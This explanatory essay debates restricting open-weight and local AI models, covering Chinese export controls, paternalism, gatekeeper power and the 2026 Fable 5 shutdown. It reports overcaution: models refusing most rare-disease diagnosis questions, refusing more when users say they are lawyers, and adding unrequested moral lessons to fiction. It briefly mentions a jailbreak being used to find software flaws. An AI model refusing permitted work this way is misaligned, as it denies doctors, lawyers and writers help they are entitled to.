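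The re-uploads support both Peng and MacCarthy. A group of committed users defeated the removal, as Peng would expect. But anyone who came to Civitai looking for a model of a celebrity or a classmate no longer found one, and had to find out where the copies had gone and what they were called. Pressure from payment companies, which never handled the files, also proved effective, but it only works on sites that need revenue and doesn't stop free file sharing.

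### Suppliers beyond American law

No American rule can directly stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing them. He infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable.

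China has strong reasons to allow open-weight releases. They help its developers gain users, investment and goodwill abroad. Cheung and Wang add that they help make up for China's limited computing power, which DeepSeek's founder put at 5% of America's. Developers around the world improve the published models, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Chinese banks, ministries and military units can also run the models offline, so no foreign company can cut off their access.

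Webster expects Beijing to restrict releases only if the security risks outweigh these benefits and it can't reduce them in another way. He doubts that fear of dissidents would be the reason, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach a large audience. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that AI can help design a pathogen seems more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they might keep allowing releases but require developers to filter training data. Officials may also feel they have time, since American laboratories are about six months ahead and would probably run into new dangers first.

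China has shown signs of tightening control over its AI models since July 2026. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), a US think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options reportedly included barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the discussion to growing concern about what the models can do in cyberattacks.

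On 16 October, China published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its export-control list. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports that the prohibited group would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

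The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreigners access to a model while withholding its weights, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* calls the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The size of the shift depends on whether officials treat an upload to a public site as an export and how readily they approve exports of restricted technology. GLM-5.3, which is good at finding and exploiting flaws, would be an obvious test case.

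Small models might escape these limits. The draft targets top-ranked foundation models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). Cheung and Wang describe a similar proposal by the legal scholar Chen Bing, under which basic models would need only registration, frontier models would need a security assessment, and the most sensitive technology would mostly stay closed. Under such a system, people could keep downloading new Chinese models for their laptops. Those models might improve more slowly over time, because developers outside the large laboratories would have fewer strong open models to distil.

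MacCarthy sees cooperation with China as the answer to the limits of American law. He points out that the two countries already work together against child abuse networks and scam centres, and thinks they could also cooperate on narrow technical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argues that the United States would have more leverage if it made safety testing a condition of access to its market for every model, foreign or domestic, open or closed.

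An agreement between the two governments would leave out other suppliers. The French company Mistral AI published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026, The Next Web reported. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which The Rundown AI described as an American alternative to Chinese models. American law can bind Amazon, but France or the European Union would have to act to limit Mistral's releases. Models small enough to run at home are cheaper to train and come from more countries. Google makes Gemma in the United States, Alibaba makes Qwen in China and LG makes EXAONE in South Korea. If any of these countries stayed out of an agreement, its developers could keep supplying the rest of the world.

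## Is it paternalistic to restrict what people run on their own machines?

Restricting what adults run on their own machines is paternalistic when it is done for their own good, such as to keep them from blunt medical answers or violent fiction. A rule against helping people make pathogens isn't paternalistic, because it protects others. But it can still burden millions of people who have no interest in making one, and that complaint is harder to answer than the charge of paternalism.

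### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

1. this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other person has not consented;
3. the first party's only reason is the belief that it will benefit the other person or protect them from harm.

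The third condition matters most for local models. Suppose one government bans a model because users might harm themselves by following its advice, and another bans the same model because criminals use it to break into hospital computers. Both bans take the same file away from the same people, but only the first is paternalistic. Governments often pass laws for mixed reasons, and Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strict. A practical test is whether the danger to other people would justify the rule on its own.

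A ban on publishing weights restricts the developer, but it can still be paternalistic towards users. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, and his example is protecting smokers by banning the manufacture of cigarettes. *On Liberty* similarly argues that the main objection to bans on selling a product is that they limit the buyer's freedom, not the seller's.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force against its members only to prevent harm to others, which philosophers call the harm principle. A person's own good, he wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant".

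Few people reject every kind of paternalism. Mill imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time for a warning. He thought a bystander could pull the person back, since the person doesn't want to fall into the river. Soft paternalism allows this kind of interference to protect people who don't know the danger or aren't competent to judge it. If the person understands the risk and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets them go, while a hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop them.

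*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) gives two arguments against this kind of interference. The first is that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or at least less good than refusing it. The second is that people have a right to run their own lives, whatever the consequences. Evidence about AI could weaken the first argument but not the second.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend a milder option, the "nudge", which steers people towards a choice without forbidding the others or making them much more costly. The trained refusals in an open-weight model work somewhat like a nudge, because an adult who dislikes them can remove them or download an altered copy.

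### What people want from local models

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and adapt models on their own hardware. They collected posts and comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments in detail.

Members often cited privacy. One used a language model in therapy and needed to keep patients' words off other companies' servers. Members also wanted reliability, and one complained that unannounced updates to a hosted model had broken their work. Others objected to refusals, calling the safety filters on closed models "paternalistic" and comparing a model restricted for safety to a knife too dull to cut. They used "uncensored" models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things.

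Avoiding refusals does not seem to have been the main reason people ran models locally. Lee and colleagues counted 129 remarks about privacy, 34 about censorship and 42 about role-play. These counts depend partly on which discussions the researchers chose, but they suggest that the charge of paternalism covers only part of what users would lose. Someone who wants a private model that never changes has an objection other than paternalism, because a restriction would still be a loss to them even if its purpose was to protect others.

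The study is weak evidence about AI users in general. Its subjects were already interested in local models, and the researchers picked the threads with the most comments. Reddit users tend to be younger and more often male than the general population, and Lee and colleagues had no demographic data on this forum. The paper gives its sample as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in one place but describes it differently elsewhere. One forum member doubted that local models would become popular, arguing that casual users care more about convenience than privacy.

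### How often models refuse legitimate requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on eight sets of medical and biological questions. The model refused 17% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 20% of questions about research abstracts. On a test of diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused almost none of these questions.

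Fable 5 failed to answer 258 of the licensing questions correctly, mostly because it refused. All three other models answered 215 of those correctly, so the refused questions were not especially hard. When Fable 5 did answer, it was at least as accurate as the others.

Most Claude users probably had a better experience than these figures suggest. Okonkwo and colleagues used Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that a blocked request there stops unless the customer has set up a fallback. In the Claude apps, a less capable model answers most blocked questions by default. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 before its launch, the system switched models on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

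In August, Anthropic narrowed the safeguard, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its own tests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The refusals had already annoyed customers. The founder of a company that routes requests to different models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

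Other tests found far fewer refusals. In *HealMed* (2026), four closed models from OpenAI and Google refused between 0% and 0.44% of open-ended medical questions across nine languages. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused ten of 610 conversations about mental health, Fable 5 refused three, and the other models refused none. Frequent refusal of medical questions therefore looks like a fault of particular safeguards, not of closed models in general.

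Unaltered open-weight models refuse legitimate requests too. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 of them, mostly older ones, and they refused from 0.26% to 40.7% of harmless prompts. How often a model refused harmless requests had almost no connection with how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata, a model from India, had the highest rate of needless refusals and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful prompts. One small Qwen model refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, so a developer doesn't have to accept many needless refusals to get a safe model.

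Lawyers who use local models to protect confidential files can find that the models refuse harmless requests. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) tested four small open-weight models on a gaming graphics card, using harmless requests about subjects such as violence and crime. Three of the models refused more often when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a supreme court. In a test with paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments, introducing the user as supreme court counsel raised Llama 3.1's refusals in English from 19% to 69%. Qwen 3 almost never refused. A local user can switch to such a model, or remove the refusals, without asking permission.

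### Blunt medical questions and dark fiction

Suppose a laptop owner uses one local model for three purposes. The first is to get a frank account of how an illness is likely to progress, or to write a novel narrated by a serial killer. The owner is a competent adult, and any harm would fall mainly on them. Withholding the model for the owner's own good would be hard paternalism, and the objection to that is strong.

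A model, particularly a small one, may answer a medical question incorrectly. Soft paternalism supports telling users about that risk. Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poison, because no buyer would want to be ignorant of the danger. A developer could similarly publish how often its model gets medical questions wrong. An adult who knows the error rate can decide whether to ask anyway.

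The objection is even stronger for fiction, though there is less evidence that AI models interfere with it. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) held 24 writing sessions with one of Google's models. It added unrequested moral lessons in five of the 12 sessions on harmless themes, such as making breakfast, but in only one of the 12 on dark themes, such as a serial killer. The sessions didn't test requests for graphic violence or sex. Some fiction can also hurt other people, for example when a student writes a sexual story about a real classmate and shares it at school.

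A government needs a better reason to ban a local model than a company needs to decline a request on its own servers. When the company declines, people are still free to look elsewhere, including to a local model, but a ban removes that option.

Anthropic may not be acting paternalistically when it blocks biology questions on Fable 5, since its stated reason is that people could use the model to make biological weapons. The rule can block a patient's question, but it is meant to protect other people. The refusals are therefore poor evidence of paternalism. They are good evidence that safeguards against a few dangerous people can burden many harmless ones.

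### Help with self-harm

Next, the owner asks the model for help with self-harm. The owner is still the person in most danger, but the request may not reflect a free and considered choice. Mill would warn an adult who chose to take a risk, but not stop them. He made an exception for people who were delirious or too agitated to think clearly, which may well cover someone in an acute crisis.

Dworkin describes another argument for stepping in, which is that people know they can become depressed, so they might all agree in advance to a short intervention if they became suicidal. Others would then have time to find out whether they were ill and to try to help. This would respect what people want when they are well, even if it overrides what they want in the crisis.

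Both arguments support delay and an offer of help. People disagree about what to do if the wish persists and the person is well informed, as someone with a terminal illness might be. A soft paternalist would respect the decision, while a hard paternalist might still intervene. People who believe we must always respect one another's rational choices would agree with the soft paternalist.

A hosted service can interrupt a conversation with someone in crisis and direct them to a crisis line. On a local model, a trained refusal that offers help fits the soft paternalist's case quite well, because it can slow down someone in crisis but an adult with another reason for asking can get around it. It doesn't help someone who already uses a copy without refusals. But an argument for a brief delay in a crisis can't justify permanently taking such copies away from every adult. There is also little evidence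 on how often people in crisis turn to local models, or on what happens when they do.

### Help to make a pathogen

Finally, suppose the owner asks for help making a pathogen that could spread to other people. The reason to refuse is to protect others, which the harm principle allows, so refusing is not paternalistic. Owning the laptop doesn't change this, just as owning a kitchen doesn't give someone the right to build a bomb in it.

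But as Mill warned, a risk of harm to others does not always justify interference. A government would still have to show that a restriction prevents enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks. Someone who opposes a ban on open-weight models can argue that it would fail or that its drawbacks would be too great, but not that it is paternalistic toward would-be attackers.

The same weights serve all three purposes. A hosted service can answer the medical question, offer help to the person in crisis and refuse the request about the pathogen, but a government that bans the weights takes away all three uses. The developer can partly separate these uses by keeping the dangerous subject out of the training data.

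### A rule aimed at a few people burdens everyone

Critics can accept the harm principle and still object that almost everyone a restriction affects is innocent. A made-up example shows how lopsided the numbers can be. Suppose 10 million people ask a hosted model about biology, and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else. It then stops nine attackers and blocks about 100,000 innocent people. In general:

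innocent people blocked per attacker stopped = (innocent users × share wrongly blocked) ÷ (attackers × share stopped)

In this case, the company wrongly blocks about 11,000 people for each attacker it stops. If it cut wrongful blocks by 85% without missing more attackers, that number would fall to about 1,700. A successful ban on a model's weights has a much worse ratio because it blocks every would-be user. With the same 10 million people, it would block a million for each attacker, even if it stopped all ten attackers.

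Whether such a ratio is acceptable depends on what each side stands to lose. If each blocked person loses ten minutes, 11,000 people lose about 1,850 hours in total. That would be a large loss for stopping one spammer but a very small one for preventing a pandemic. People who lose a model they depend on for private work lose much more than ten minutes.

Critics also object to being treated as suspects. Mill warned that almost any freedom makes some offence easier, so a government can use crime prevention to justify limiting nearly anything. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) reports that 18 versions of language models refused 75% of requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority or allowed a justified exception. They often refused even when the request posed no separate danger. Sokhansanj adds that hosted services' restrictions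 can restrict legitimate education and political organising. Critics also ask who should have the power to decide which requests are suspicious.

Users who explain themselves may not get fewer refusals. In the tests by Kucherenko and colleagues, the lawyers' introductions made refusals more common. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the statement that Fable 5 was assisting a doctor, the model still refused 91% of the rare-disease cases it had refused before.

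Supporters of restrictions can reply that societies already accept burdens like this for dangerous goods. Mill wrote that banning poisons would be right if they were used only for murder, but they also have useful purposes, so any restriction affects honest buyers too. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because getting one would always be expensive and sometimes impossible. But he accepted requiring sellers to record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would be a small burden on honest buyers and would make it harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

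The European Union has stricter rules on chemicals that people can turn into explosives. Private buyers need a licence to have the most dangerous concentrations of some chemicals, and can't have them at all if their country doesn't offer one. Sellers must report suspicious purchases. These rules inconvenience some honest people to protect the public from a small number of bombers, and few would call them paternalistic.

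A hosted AI service already keeps something like Mill's register in its account records and logs. A register works much less well for a local model. A list of the people who downloaded the weights would soon be out of date, and recording what they do at home would destroy the privacy that many of them chose the model for. Mill also suggested special restrictions on people who had already been violent when drunk. A court could similarly bar a convicted hacker from using certain models. This would leave everyone else unrestricted, but it wouldn't prevent a first attack.

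The measures that Mill thought fairest are therefore hard to apply to a model someone runs at home. Preventing the weights from being released is more effective but burdens far more people, so only a much more serious danger can justify it. Removing one dangerous subject from a model before release is fairer than withholding the whole model, because a novelist or a lawyer loses almost nothing. A law against having a dangerous model would apply inside people's homes and need its own justification.

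### Children

The argument changes when the user is a child. Mill made an exception for children, and Dworkin describes the usual view that anyone who wants to interfere with a competent adult must justify it, whereas with a child the burden of proof falls on whoever objects. The law already overrides children's wishes on serious matters, for instance by requiring blood transfusions that their religious beliefs forbid. Calling it paternalistic to keep a ten-year-old away from erotic role-play is therefore no objection. Older teenagers are a harder case, because a 16-year-old may need a blunt answer about contraception and be able to understand it.

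Hosted services can check a user's age, for example by asking for an identity document or estimating age from how the person writes. These checks can fail, but a local model performs none, so it responds the same way to a parent and a child using the same computer.

Checking ages earlier would still leave gaps. A download site could ask for proof of age, but a child could use a parent's copy. An app store could check before installing a chat program, but a teenager with a PC could get another program elsewhere. The cost of a powerful computer wouldn't stop them either, since the smallest models run on a phone. Installing a local model used to take some skill, and members of r/LocalLLaMA complained about the difficulty. They also welcomed PocketPal, an app that makes it easy to chat with a model on a phone.

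Controls are probably most practical on the child's own device. A parent can limit which programs the child installs and choose a model whose refusals haven't been removed, perhaps with a separate filter. This leaves the decision to the family and doesn't affect other adults' machines. It works less well when the child knows more about computers than the parents do, or when the parents don't supervise.

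A government could instead allow only models that are suitable for children. Restricting adults this way would not be paternalism in Dworkin's sense, because the purpose would be to protect children. But it would limit every adult to those models, even in homes with no children. That would be hard to justify while parents can restrict their own children's devices.

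## Who would decide which models people may have?

A company or public authority has to apply any restriction, even one that protects people from serious harm, and this gives it power over everyone else. Such a gatekeeper can make mistakes, give in to political pressure or favour its own business. When people run models at home, the gatekeeper loses much of its power over how they use AI but keeps most of its power over which new models exist.

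### An early warning about licensing

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) stated this objection early and at length. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Many of the people who wrote the white paper were connected to OpenAI or Google. Six weeks earlier, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had suggested that the greatest risks from a technology usually come from the people who control it.

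Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a pen or a computer is. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the full model from the public and let people use only a narrow service, such as a chat window. People inside the company that developed the model can still fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everyone else grows.

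Howard expected everyone who wants power to try to get the full model. Rich companies and governments could train their own, which he thought would cost about $100 million. Others could steal the weights or get jobs at the companies and agencies that control them. A licensing board would have the final say over who could build the technology, and he thought it might become the most powerful group in the world.

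He also calls attempts to control models pointless because weights are easy to copy. This is consistent with his fear of concentrated power if the controls stop the honest public but not thieves, large companies or governments.

Howard's argument is mainly about a world in which AI becomes extremely powerful. If progress levels off, he expects unnecessary rules and some unfair advantage for large companies, which he says "we can live with". But a freely downloadable model would also be most dangerous if AI became extremely powerful. Howard replies that most people would use such a model to create and protect, so defenders would far outnumber attackers. Their numbers help only if they can act in time, and even a million well-meaning people with the same model may not be able to stop a pandemic started by one attacker.

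Instead of licences, Howard would hold people liable for harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and tighten security at places like chemical laboratories. None of these measures requires anyone to decide who may have a model. But liability comes after the harm, and it is hard to apply when the culprit worked at home and left no record with any company. Laboratory security works better against misuse of local models, because a guard or a locked machine can stop an attacker even when nobody can monitor the attacker's computer.

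### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Three years later, a large part of the technology industry made a milder version of Howard's argument. NVIDIA's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, came out on 24 July 2026, after American officials had threatened action against Chinese models. It had 25 signatories at first, according to *Open weights, open questions*, a ComplexDiscovery article for legal and security professionals. OpenAI and Google joined within days. By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories, and Microsoft has since stopped adding names.

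The signatories argue that open weights let small firms, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. They say customers can keep control of their data and avoid being locked into a single provider, and that the resulting competition among developers, chipmakers and cloud companies lowers prices and keeps the gains from AI out of "a few hands". Two days earlier, nearly 200 start-ups had similarly warned that a ban on Chinese models would raise their costs and entrench a handful of American providers.

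The letter also argues that it is unsafe for a country to rely on a few closed models, because they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect and each one is a single point of failure. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that more people can find and fix flaws in an open model.

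Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would protect companies like his own from competition, but he said that had never been his goal.

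Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them for military superiority or to repress its own people. Whether that government publishes the weights makes no difference. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. He supports three measures:

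- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- acting against industrial-scale distillation;
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that someone with a capable enough model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to get, and that defending against it would take years, as it did for Covid-19 even with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up vaccines.

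Neither side offers evidence that settles this, and the answer probably differs by field. In cybersecurity, a defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse a break-in after closed models refused to help. In biology, a model that designs a vaccine in a day can't manufacture it or get it to billions of people. The letter's argument is based mostly on software, so it is much weaker for pathogens.

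Mandatory testing would still create a gatekeeper, because someone has to set the pass mark. The same test could be harder for open-weight models to pass. Howard pointed out in 2023 that an open model can never offer the same safety guarantees as an approved closed one, even with identical training, because anyone can fine-tune it. If the test covers what a model can do once users have removed its safeguards, a developer may be allowed to sell access to a model but not to publish its weights. The extra risk might justify this, but the rule would favour closed models in practice.

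### Who profits from which rules

Critics see the closed laboratories' warnings as attempts at regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Axios reported in July that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who said that scrutiny of open-weight models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Sacks also accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

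Masnick (2026) makes a similar charge in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, published on the technology blog Techdirt. In the rest of the headline, he says that Anthropic only wants to ban everything that makes such models good. He notes that the company has never released an open-weight model. He also finds its complaints about distillation hypocritical, because Anthropic built a library of pirated books and had to pay authors a large settlement. He sees distillation as learning from others' results, much as AI companies learned from other people's writing.

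The letter's supporters have money at stake too. ComplexDiscovery points out that NVIDIA sells the hardware people use to run their own models, that Meta and Mistral publish weights, and that the venture capital firms that signed fund start-ups that can't afford the best closed models. AI News adds that NVIDIA, IBM and Dell sell more computing whenever customers have more models to run, whichever laboratory made them. Ollama, LM Studio and Unsloth, whose software helps people run models locally, also signed. NVIDIA has a further reason to prefer its own letter to Amodei's proposals, the first of which would stop it from selling powerful chips to China.

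OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they sell closed models, so the dispute is not simply between closed laboratories and everyone else. Both companies also publish smaller open-weight models, and signing committed them to little because the letter did not support or oppose any particular bill. The closed laboratories also disagree about how strict the rules should be. According to Axios, OpenAI endorsed a weaker version of a Massachusetts safety bill than Anthropic had. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules.

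Anthropic supports rules that would bind Anthropic itself, which is evidence against the simplest form of the regulatory capture charge. But a large company can sometimes gain from a costly rule because its smaller rivals find it harder to pay. If a required test cost $2 million, for example, it would add 1% to the cost of a $200 million training run but double the cost of a $2 million one. Amodei speaks well of proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which would remove much of this effect. The exemption would not help small developers of highly capable models, who would be the most serious competitors.

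A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check its evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong. NVIDIA would profit from open weights and Anthropic from limits on them, but open weights could still be good for everyone, and limits could still prevent an attack.

### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government had already restricted who could use some AI models a month before the letter. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Three days later, Khawam reports, the company received a Commerce Department directive requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

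Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique uncovering a few minor, known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

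The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models came back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

A single letter had therefore taken a product away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people within hours. Someone running an open-weight model at home would not have been affected. Willison (2026) thought in *Open letters about AI development* that what happened to Fable 5 made the industry's fear of restrictions on open weights reasonable. Most customers probably suffered little practical harm, since they could switch to another model. The harm would be much greater if most capable models came from a few companies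 and the government shut down several of them at once.

But the power to switch a model off is also a safeguard. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials apparently feared, the shutdown would have protected the public. No government could have shut the model down if its weights had been published. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but objected that this directive met none of those standards.

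The Stimson Center, a US foreign policy think tank, warns in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (29 June 2026) that such measures concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. The directive followed a public clash between Anthropic and the administration over military use of Claude. The center doesn't claim to know the officials' motive, but notes that a government can use safety controls to punish companies that displease it. Other countries also learned that the United States could cut off their access at will, which may lead them to choose Chinese models instead.

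Companies can also misuse their position. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic notified users when a weaker model answered a blocked request, except in cases flagged as suspected distillation. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too, two days after the release. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which gives it a record of their private work. A local model's behaviour doesn't change after it is downloaded, though its developer could have trained hidden faults into it.

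The Stimson Center would rather spend money on making computer systems harder to attack. It accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right, but it expects open-weight models to match Mythos within a year and thinks restrictions waste the time available to prepare. It also criticises the administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the budget of the federal cybersecurity agency. That cut is a good reason to worry about American defences, but it doesn't show that restricting models took money from them, and a government could both restrict models and fund defences.

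### Whether local models spread power

Access to a model is only one kind of power, though the letter's supporters say that open weights keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Lee, Li and Widder draw on earlier critics of this claim in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026). Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that an open release can widen access without sharing profits or decision-making power. David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued that even the most open models don't let people participate meaningfully as long as a few companies own most of the computing power needed to train and run them.

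Local models partly answer that second criticism, because the user's own device supplies the computing power to run them. People can also adapt published models, and have derived many thousands from Alibaba's Qwen. But hardly anyone can train a leading model from scratch, so home users depend on a limited number of developers to keep publishing weights. Those developers can also attach conditions. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets people download and fine-tune the model, but companies that earn a lot by selling access to it need a separate agreement.

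Lee and colleagues examined another source of dependence, the software that runs models on ordinary computers. They studied llama.cpp, a free program that the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA on a computer's main processor instead of an expensive graphics card. Popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it. The researchers collected 7,681 changes the project had accepted by March 2026, sorted them by the part of the program they affected, and identified who wrote them. They also read company announcements, contributors' blogs and the project's own discussions.

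Independent programmers wrote about 65% of the accepted changes to llama.cpp in its first months but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. In February 2026, Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face. The company already hosted most of the models people wanted, and its engineers had helped write the tools that convert those models and load them into llama.cpp. Users can therefore find, convert and run a model using only software and services that one company maintains.

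Chipmakers have influence too. Vulkan is a standard that lets programs use graphics cards from different manufacturers. NVIDIA's share of the work on llama.cpp's Vulkan code grew from almost nothing to about half by 2026, and one of its additions works only on NVIDIA hardware. Model developers wrote only 6.7% of the changes needed to make their models run, and left the rest mainly to the core team and volunteers.

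These parties have different kinds of power, and users can escape some of them more easily than others.

| Decision | Who mostly makes it | What a home user can do about a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which new models to publish | Developers, and the governments above them | Keep using older models |
| Which models are easy to find and download | Hugging Face | Use another site or a shared copy |
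| Which models llama.cpp supports | The core team, now at Hugging Face | Copy the code and change it, with enough skill |
| Which hardware runs models well | Chipmakers, above all NVIDIA | Buy another make and perhaps accept lower speed |
| What to use the model for | The user | Not applicable |

The study does not show that Hugging Face has abused its position. Llama.cpp's licence still lets anyone copy and modify it, and Hugging Face can't disable a program or model already on someone's laptop. Rival companies, including Google, Amazon and AMD, have invested in Hugging Face, and it reportedly turned down $500 million from NVIDIA so that no single investor would have too much influence. The study's count of code changes measures work rather than control, and the researchers sometimes had to guess a programmer's employer from an online profile.

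Some of the study's evidence supports the view that local models spread power. Llama.cpp runs on 17 kinds of hardware system, and Apple, Huawei, AMD and Intel all have a visible share of its downloads. In data centres, NVIDIA takes 80 to 90% of the revenue from AI chips. A home user has more choice of hardware than a cloud customer, though NVIDIA leads in both markets.

The most serious dependence is on the supply of new models. Chinese companies designed 36 of the model types that llama.cpp supports, twice as many as the largest American technology companies. If the Chinese government restricted releases, people could keep the models they have, but those models would fall further behind each year. Lee and colleagues propose public funding for the software that runs local models. This would make the software less dependent on Hugging Face but would not help with the supply of new models.

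### Concentrated power and widespread danger

Some people fear gatekeepers because, if a few organisations control capable AI, one of them may abuse its position or a government may force it to. Others fear open weights because one of the millions of people who could have a dangerous model may use it to kill. Reducing one risk can increase the other, but the risk from gatekeepers can be serious even where the risk from open weights is small, so a government has to assess each separately.

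In both cases, the risk depends on how many people or organisations could do the harm and how likely each is to do it. If each acts independently:

chance that at least one does the harm = 1 − (1 − chance for each) ^ number of them

Suppose 100,000 people have a model that could help them carry out a mass attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is about 10%. Suppose instead that ten companies control the model, and each has a 1% chance of seriously abusing its power that year. The chance of at least one abuse is also about 10%, although any one company is 10,000 times as likely to do harm as any one person. These numbers are invented, but they show why it isn't enough to say that most people are good or that companies are responsible.

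Whether a harm can be corrected matters as much as how likely it is. If one of ten companies overcharges or censors its customers, they can move to another, and a court or an election may correct the abuse. If there were only one company, abuse might be less likely than with ten, but customers would have no alternative. A court cannot undo a pandemic, and perhaps could not undo the rule of a government that used AI to make its own power permanent. Howard and Amodei both treat concentrated power as a possible catastrophe for this reason, though Howard focuses mainly on companies and licensing boards and Amodei on authoritarian states.

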